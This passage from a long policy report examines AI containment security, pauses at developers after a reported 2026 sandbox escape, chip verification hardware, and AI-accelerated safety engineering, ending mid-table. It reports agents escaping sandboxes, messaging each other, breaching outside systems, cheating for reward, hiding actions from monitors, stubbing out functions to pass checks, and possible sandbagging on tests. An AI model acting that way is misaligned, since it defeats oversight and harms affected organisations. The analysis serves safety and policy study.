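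This is a goal, and the Task Force cannot build the sites itself. The lower end is ambitious, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build even without special security. The draft standard therefore concentrates on buildings, chips and organisational skills that companies must start preparing years in advance. RAND similarly advises companies that need to reach several security levels quickly to start the slowest parts of the higher levels while they finish the lower ones.

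The target is 27 to 51 months from the draft's publication in March 2026. Whether that is too late depends on when developers need SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say a primary case for SL5 is a company close to fully automating AI research, because its models would be extremely valuable to a rival state. They note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. If these arrived at the start of that year, SL5 would be six months to two and a half years late. Companies could save up to six months by deciding to switch SL5 on in advance, but they would still need years of preparation.

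Companies do not publish which security level they have reached. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few were perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some were well behind. Thiergart also thought the work towards SL5 was already "about three years late". The estimate is now 18 months old, and since then at least Anthropic has built prototypes of isolated working environments and begun using restricted computing clusters. Neither would amount to SL5 without buildings, chips and staff vetting of the same standard.

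### The July incident at OpenAI

Isolation has to keep attackers out and models in, and these two jobs share many but not all of their defences. The draft SL5 standard does not yet include measures specific to misaligned AI. Thiergart doubts that any system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but thinks containment can still give people time to find better solutions.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its released products have, to measure their full abilities. The sandboxes were meant to keep the models off the internet and, in most tests, to prevent AI agents from communicating with one another. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents exchanged messages, reached the internet, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI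 models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Agents first reached the internet on 26 May, during training, and an internal team saw unauthorised messages and internet access later that month. On 5 July, other staff opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders handling the incident did not know how significant the messages were. They repaired the affected service and restarted the tests, but by 8 July agents had regained access to the internet and to one another. The intrusion at Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to the full investigation on 19 July, 54 days after the first internet access.

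The design of the test also contributed to the incident. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up on such tasks and tried increasingly risky ways to obtain the answers. OpenAI identified four patterns behind their behaviour: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and taking on goals from other agents. Better isolation could have limited the damage, but it would not have removed these tendencies.

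Monitoring also had gaps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and internal use, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

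Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They reported in October that one flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

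Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

### How long developers paused

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed this work in a limited form fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately. Longer pauses followed at OpenAI and Anthropic.

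| Developer and period | Work stopped | Stated reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Strengthen isolation and monitoring after the July incident and signs that its Astra model might be dangerous in cybersecurity | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model had gained limited internet access | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
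| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Improve alignment and security | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of its next model | Protect weights better and improve alignment | At least 6 weeks, until January |

OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* notes that the August pause did not cover all research, training or products, but the two-week figure understates the disruption. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many tests and training jobs for Astra were waiting to move to safer systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

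The new safeguards also require ongoing compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. Even if all training needed 20 percent more compute, fivefold annual growth in compute would make up for that in about six weeks (log 1.2 ÷ log 5 ≈ 0.11 years). Investigating the incident was probably cheap by comparison. Experts told Fortune that it likely used $4 million to $15 million of compute, though OpenAI's total costs are unknown (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

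Anthropic's current delay, which did not follow a security incident, postpones a large training run and shifts staff towards safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. The first group came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. Small-scale research continues, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News.

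Anthropic has also set up highly restricted computing clusters and begun requiring their use for its most sensitive models. It plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithms, and it is replacing outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count is evidence of a large effort, but not of how serious the issues were or how many remain. Amodei considers the number typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry.

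### What the pauses show

A company that pauses its own work chooses both how long to stop and what counts as success. A six-week pause may reflect how much delay the company can tolerate as much as how long the repairs take. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will postpone training again if the improvements are insufficient in January. The company would make that decision itself. The Spanish-language site Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

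OpenAI's record is a better guide to whether short repairs are enough. Repairing the affected service in early July took about three days, and agents got around the new restrictions almost at once. After the two-week pause in August, The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* asked whether the changes would prevent another incident. About a month later, a research model reached the internet again, and OpenAI stopped work for 11 days. The September failure was smaller and OpenAI contained it, which suggests that some of the August work helped. But two weeks had not been enough to find every important weakness.

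During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape sandboxes and reach the internet, and the company then fixed these flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while evading the company's monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the testers missed, which a stronger model might find.

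The pauses show that developers can make substantial changes in weeks when they prioritise them. We can't infer from the pauses how long complete protection would take, since no company has demonstrated it. In a better test, outsiders would set the standard beforehand and try to break the defences afterwards.

### Missing or neglected engineering?

A safeguard may be missing because nobody has built a suitable one, or because a developer has not used one that exists. Bengio and colleagues describe the second problem, a gap in practice.

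SL5 belongs mostly to the first case. RAND and Nevo both describe facilities and components that companies cannot buy today, and the necessary chip features take years to develop. OpenAI's tests also uncovered previously unreported software flaws. A company cannot patch a flaw it does not know about, but it can add other layers of protection in case one fails.

Much of the evidence from the 2026 incidents fits the second case. OpenAI's tests found misconfigurations in its own services as well as unknown flaws, and a configuration error led to the September incident. Before July, the company had not extended its existing monitoring to all runs with tools, and a warning from May had not reached the people who needed it. In August it began to design its network so that compromising one component would not be enough to reach the internet. RAND had already recommended at least two independent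 layers for SL3 in 2024, though for protecting weights, not test environments. OpenAI also made many changes within weeks, which suggests that its engineers already knew how to make them.

Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits described the July incident as "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The newsletter AI Central, which quotes Guido, blames OpenAI's engineering decisions and criticises the proposed remedies for focusing on audits and assessments rather than on sandbox design, fixes for known flaws and rules for dangerous tests. Part of this criticism is persuasive, but turning off some safeguards was deliberate, because testing a model's full abilities requires it. The more serious mistake was relying on isolation that could not withstand the models under test. AI Central also says little about the previously unknown flaws, which better management alone would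 not have revealed.

Some failures fit neither case neatly. One of the flaws OpenAI found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew that it created a security problem. With no clear reason to hurry, they had not released a new version, so the fix went months without reaching users.

Nevo argues that even a competent company may neglect security, because it bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and competition discourages it from spending more on security than its rivals do. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. Such decisions leave models less protected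 than existing methods allow.

OpenAI says it "cannot assume" that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace with its models. The incidents suggest that developers could have closed a good part of the containment gap earlier with methods they already had. A delay of a few weeks can help them do so now, if they use the time well. It helps much less with SL5, because six weeks is under 4 percent of the shortest lead time implied by the Task Force's schedule.

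## Is the hardware for verifying AI agreements ready?

Nvidia already offers software that reports where its AI chips are. Chips that could let a rival verify what they are computing are still at an early stage, and their designers expect the work to take several years. Inspectors could do some of this verification sooner, but they would see more of a developer's secrets.

### What would rivals have to prove?

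If two rivals agree to slow AI development, each can gain by cheating while the other complies, so both want evidence they can check. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, warns that without better verification technology, governments may have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. An agreement meant to slow development could then end up pausing it.

In 1963, as War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive checks.

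The same article imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of compute and let the other side monitor it. Each would need to know where the other's chips are, whether they are training a model or running one, and how large the job is. The size of a job is

compute used = number of chips × useful operations per second × seconds

Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model above this level has high-impact capabilities. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips reach the limit in 29 days and 1,000 chips in about 290. Counting chips shows how much a developer could have computed, but checking whether all of that computation went into one model requires a record of what the chips did.

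| Method | What it can show | Does it need new chips? | Time until usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Not for recent chips | Already in limited use |
| Signed records | What a chip computed, and how much | Partly | Unclear, few prototypes |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | The same, with protection against a hostile owner | Yes, for the full version | Several years |
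| Power and network monitoring | Whether chips are probably training a model | No | Unclear, few prototypes |
| On-site inspection | Whether a site matches what its owner declared | No | Depends mostly on access |

### Locating a chip

A server can estimate a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply, as PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* explains. Because no signal travels faster than light,

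distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends its request must come from within 1,500 kilometres of that server. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can make it seem closer only by stealing the secret key that identifies the chip and answering from another machine. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

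Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, uses an open-source program that customers install on their own servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the software estimates location from network delays and data about the hardware. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it also checks cryptographically that chips from the two newest generations are genuine.

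On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the software, which covers more than 100,000 GPUs (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). It has not given a deadline. For comparison, the Colossus 2 site alone has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s.

Until then, the industry had disputed that tracking was possible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that of course they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In September, the Center for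 Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found that signal-based checks were also the cheapest option (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026).

Nvidia's announcement leaves little doubt that companies can build location tracking, but it doesn't show that tracking would stop smugglers. As Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, an operator could decline to install the software while it was voluntary. If every chip had to report its location, inspectors could at least investigate the ones that didn't.

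A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. According to IFP, the White House has claimed that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A location check would have found those chips in Thailand, as expected.

### Signed records of workloads

A chip can keep a record of its work and sign it with a secret key, so that any later change to the record invalidates the signature. Part of this technology already exists in confidential computing, which encrypts data while a chip processes it and lets a device produce signed statements about its security settings. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending these statements to training, starting with how many FLOP a model used. When the paper was written, confidential computing on GPUs could not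 handle jobs spread across several chips, which all frontier training requires, but Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of GPUs would.

A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the record, but the record may have been false from the start. Inspectors can look for false records by re-running a random sample of the work. If a share f of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

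1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, whether the developer has thousands of records or millions. This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false record. The checks also miss chips whose work the developer leaves out of the records.

IFP considers none of these methods mature and says that most of the promising ones have not become working prototypes. It estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, even by what it calls optimistic measures. The cost of equipment is another obstacle. A single rack of modern AI servers can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions.

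A $50 million cluster is expensive for a small research group, but it would cost only about half a percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The lack of prototypes is therefore partly due to low investment, and it is weak evidence of how long a well-funded programme would take. IFP proposes a joint programme with industry, including a contest in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements undetected, followed by a pilot data centre that can verify its own workloads.

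### A sealed chip with a second processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to work even when the owner of the chip is a hostile state. Petrie and colleagues would seal each AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a separate chip through which all data and instructions pass. Suppose two countries have agreed on a limit for training compute. The system would then work roughly as follows:

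1. Each guarantee processor observes what its AI chip does and counts the operations.
2. The processors in a data centre exchange signed messages and add up the compute for the whole job.
3. They issue a signed statement that the model used less than the permitted amount, without revealing the exact figure or how the developer trained the model.
4. If somebody tries to open an enclosure, a separate system erases the secret keys inside, so the chip can no longer sign statements.

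Participants could stop there, or have the guarantee processor enforce rules by blocking training runs above the limit. The chip's owner or a group of states could have the power to change those rules. The processor could also require an update every three months, for example, and stop the chip if none arrived.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the companion engineering report, keeps the guarantee processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can design and manufacture them. It suggests certifying the processor in a similar way to existing hardware that protects secret keys.

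Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they warn that strong physical security and sophisticated verification protocols could take several years, and that early versions may have to compromise on both. One early version would use a custom network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. It would probably arrive sooner but give less protection against a state with physical access to the machine.

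Even the finished system would verify some things much better than others. It could count operations, but it could not determine whether a model that searches for software flaws is helping someone repair them or exploit them. It could also run capability tests during training and stop a model that scored too high. But a developer might train the model to do badly on those tests, and Petrie and colleagues describe detecting this as a very difficult open problem.

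### Checks that need no new chips

Power meters can record how much electricity a data centre's equipment draws, which gives clues about the type of work it is doing. Network traffic also gives clues, because chips that train one model together must exchange results constantly, whereas separate copies of a finished model can answer users with little contact between them. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary use because much of it is the same kind of computation.

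Inspectors could compare these clues with what they find on site. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could work alongside a developer's employees, question them and examine the equipment, as they do at banks and nuclear power plants. Together, these methods would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide.

Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI, is less optimistic. He told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States lacks the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped.

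The two views differ partly because they assume different amounts of access. An inspector who can go anywhere and question anyone needs few special devices, but could also learn how a rival improves its models. IFP describes a possible compromise in which an AI system examines confidential records, reports only whether the developer broke the agreement, and then erases its memory. Both sides would have to trust that system, and this method is not mature either.

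Petrie and colleagues accept that inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work could start sooner than flexHEGs. If the states involved trusted each other enough, these methods might make flexHEGs unnecessary.

IFP suggests using satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales to find undeclared sites. A gigawatt data centre is hard to hide, but dangerous projects will need fewer chips as algorithms improve, so intelligence agencies would have to find smaller sites.

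### How long would old chips matter?

Suppose every new AI chip includes a verification mechanism from today. Call today's installed compute 1 and let it multiply by g each year. After n years the total is gⁿ. If nobody retires the old chips, they still supply 1, so the new chips' share is

1 − g⁻ⁿ

If the computing power of chips sold keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, as it has since 2024, the installed total will eventually grow at about the same rate.

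| Time since the mechanism became standard | g = 2.5 | g = 2 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| 2 years | 84% | 75% | 56% |
| 3 years | 94% | 88% | 70% |

If design, testing and adoption take three years and computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, 84 percent of computing power will have the mechanism five years from now. Three of those five years pass before the first chip ships, so preparing the mechanism may cause more of the delay than replacing old chips. Design work can start before any agreement exists.

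Slower growth can reverse this result. At 1.5-fold growth, new chips take about four and a half years to reach the same 84 percent, longer than the three years of preparation. An agreement that limited chip production would itself slow the replacement.

Manufacturers that stay outside the agreement also lower the share. If they supply a fifth of new computing power, the share after two years falls from 84 to 67 percent and can never exceed 80 percent. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, so Chinese chips would change the worldwide share very little at present. But in an agreement with China, the United States would most want to check those chips.

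A high share can also give false reassurance, because the old chips are still there. After two years of 2.5-fold annual growth, they make up only 16 percent of the total but still have as much computing power as the whole world has today. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, they could also do work that would need nine times as many chips now. This might be acceptable if an agreement limits only models far beyond today's. If the limit is near today's level, inspectors would have to monitor the old chips as well, for example with the seals and cameras that Petrie and colleagues suggest for hardware already in use.

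### Objections to verification hardware

Nvidia has argued that such mechanisms would make chips less secure. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that backdoors and kill switches "would be a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which cites reporting by Semafor. The company's lobbyists also told congressional staff that location tracking would create weaknesses and be easy to fool.

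The concern about kill switches is reasonable, since anyone who gained control of one could shut down a rival's data centres, but it applies to some mechanisms more than others. Fleet Intelligence can only read data, so it cannot disable a chip. In the flexHEG design, the system that erases keys is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The concern is stronger for enforced rules and compulsory updates, because whoever controls the updates could stop the chips.

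Reliability is a related problem, because a faulty sensor could erase the keys of a chip that nobody has touched. If one chip in 10,000 failed this way each month, a training run on 100,000 chips would lose ten a month. Designers can limit the damage by letting the owner restore a chip after an inspection instead of destroying it. Only long trials in real data centres would show how often these false alarms happen.

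War on the Rocks argues that each additional check may expose valuable information, and that better AI analysis increases this risk by inferring more from the same data. FlexHEGs are meant to avoid this by releasing only a narrow statement, such as whether a model stayed below a limit. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling compute could invite abuse. They recommend requiring several major states to approve any enforced rule, and argue that a system limited to verification would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. That argument is weaker for surveillance, because cheap, continuous checks are easier to misuse than occasional inspections.

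Verification would also depend on a few manufacturers. This makes adoption easier, because a requirement on Nvidia alone would reach a large part of the market, but a hidden flaw in one company's design could compromise most of the system. Petrie and colleagues would publish the designs, let foreign experts question each decision, and take sample devices apart to check that they match the designs. Countries that make no advanced chips would still rely on those that do, so Gomes wants an international body similar in role to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Gomes also says that hardware-based governance still has to address the problems of old hardware and civil liberties.

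### The bills before Congress

The Chip Security Act is the American bill closest to requiring verification hardware, though its purpose is to stop chip smuggling to China. It was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The approved version did not require companies to install location tracking or a remote shutdown, and it let the Commerce Department waive some requirements.

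Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence act. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland's sources said it had changed very little in the final negotiations. It was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

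According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the committee's version of the bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require basic mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original. The department would have two years, instead of one, to assess stronger mechanisms, and then up to two more to decide whether to require them. If the final act keeps these deadlines and passes in December 2026, basic mechanisms could become compulsory as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as the end of 2030. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would double three times between the act's passage and the first date, and 12 times by the second.

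Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the bill accepts "periodic" audits. A smuggler can move chips before an inspection unless inspectors arrive at random or with very little notice.

Other measures cover some of the gaps:

- The AI Overwatch Act, also headed for the defence act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access to advanced chips by Chinese AI companies.
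- The Match Act, the third bill in the package, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.
- The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate the rental of overseas computing power, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The department has already issued a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November.
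- The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. It passed the Senate in May and went to the House, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year, which would require every advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to check that licence before connecting. This would be closer to the flexHEG proposal, but a licence alone does not prove what a chip is computing.

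The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement applies only to chips that leave the United States. A rival would also want evidence about the chips that stay. Gomes cites 2025 data that put about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States.

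## Can AI do the safety engineering itself?

AI agents already do some engineering many times faster than people, mainly where software can check the result. Finished products have sped up less, because people still review and release the work. AI also does little to shorten construction or long trials. And because AI systems sometimes cheat, someone has to check their work.

Engineers can use AI models in their own work, so lead times may shrink as models improve, rather than stay fixed as the argument for an engineering bottleneck assumes. If a model that needs a stronger sandbox can help build one in a tenth of the time, the lead time shrinks just when the sandbox is needed. Amodei writes that AI systems are "likely to be among our best tools" for defending against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously, though he calls for a slower pace in the same essay.

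### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The failures included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

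1. An agent reads earlier results, chooses a training method and describes it in a short paper.
2. A second copy of Claude checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
3. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the trained model and adds the result to a shared leaderboard.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

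share = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that brings no improvement on even one benchmark scores zero overall, so agents can't score well by overfitting to a single test.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

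For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison of ability.

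An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training chip, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, which would pay a researcher for 6.4 hours.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The agent had optimised for this kind of audit, so the score is weak evidence about failures outside the ten.

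These experiments show that agents can quickly reduce failures that people already know how to measure. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment on them slow. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

The speed-up in ordinary software engineering is even larger. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, which automatically rejects many mistakes in how a program uses memory. Such mistakes had repeatedly made Bun crash, and they are a common source of security flaws in other software, so the project resembles some safety engineering quite closely.

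Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year. Using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, he took 11 days to produce a complete version that passed Bun's tests on every platform. At times, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong.

Sumner spent most of those days reading the agents' output and correcting their instructions. Early on, copies of Claude interfered with one another's work. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile (translate into a program that can run), they replaced some faulty functions with empty ones, which satisfied the instruction without fixing the code.

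Sumner works for Anthropic, and the one-year estimate is his own. But Willison (2026) found the Rust version of Bun inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the result is more than a demonstration. Anthropic also reports that individual developers moved ten code packages to new languages within a month.

The port had two advantages that many safety projects lack. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and an existing test suite made about a million checks. Engineers who design a sandbox for a stronger model have no original to copy, and no test suite covers every way the model could escape. Although Bun's new code passed the tests, Sumner reports that it went through 11 more rounds of security review after his team adopted it.

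### How much of the gain reaches the finished product?

Broader studies find that the gains shrink between writing code and releasing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers before and after they adopted AI tools, using similar developers from a year earlier as a control group. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

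| What they measured | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work at the later stages, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. If we use that estimate in the production function from the earlier discussion of compute, with equal weights on both inputs, unlimited AI output would raise what one stage produces by only 26 percent.

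The study measures how much developers produced, not how long a given project took, so its result doesn't mean that AI speeds up safety engineering by 30 percent. A company may have no reason to release its product more often, and a containment team needs one working sandbox rather than more releases.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or to 2.09 times the starting level. A more cautious estimate, which removes the effect of company-wide changes, is 1.46 times. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard these gains as an upper bound for the industry.

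The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent.

Developers reverted more changes than before, but reverts grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, with no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This is some evidence that automated review works for ordinary software, although He and colleagues could not measure security flaws or problems that take longer to appear.

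*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a related pattern in public AI research code from 224 organisations. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the share of pull requests reviewed by another person fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to less than 30 percent. For other AI-written code, the gap in review disappeared once the analysis weighted contributors appropriately.

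Research is harder to automate than programming. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results like conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

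The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the agents showed poor judgment, abandoning ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and answering criticism by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

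Kirgis and colleagues' main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the successful alignment agents. Chen and colleagues had given those agents a score to improve, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked theirs to decide what would count as an answer. The result is not a general measure of research ability, because it covers only two papers and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. A second model did no better on one of the papers, but newer models might do better.

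### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, is the source of a simple rule for how much a partial speed-up can achieve. If AI makes a share p of a project s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the fraction of the original time that remains is

(1 − p) + p/s

Suppose a safety project takes 36 months and AI does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, or about 10 months. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 20 percent would take 7.2 months.

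| Share AI can speed up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31 months | 26 months | 25 months |
| 50% | 27 months | 20 months | 18 months |
| 80% | 22 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 95% | 19 months | 5 months | 2 months |

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. If they run in parallel, speeding up a step helps only when that step was holding up the rest.

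The top row is roughly right for a secure data centre. If construction takes 25 of the 36 months, as it does for a typical gigawatt site, AI can help with at most 30 percent of the schedule. It may improve the plans or find scheduling mistakes, but the builders still have to pour concrete and install equipment.

Chip factories also need time to make and test each new design. Trials with human participants take weeks or months, and tamper-proof chips need long trials too. Simulations can replace some of these tests, but engineers need real measurements to know whether the simulations are right.

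### Does capability speed up just as much?

AI can shorten a safety project and still leave it further behind, because AI also accelerates capability research. Let q be the share of capability work that AI speeds up, and assume that capability's doubling time shrinks by the same formula. The number of doublings during a safety project with lead time L is then

n = L × [(1 − p) + p/s] ÷ (d × [(1 − q) + q/s])

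Without additional help from AI, a 36-month project sees nine doublings at a doubling time of four months. If AI makes its share of both kinds of work ten times as fast, the result depends on p and q:

| Share of capability work that AI speeds up | Mostly software (p = 80%) | Mostly construction (p = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 doublings | 9 doublings |
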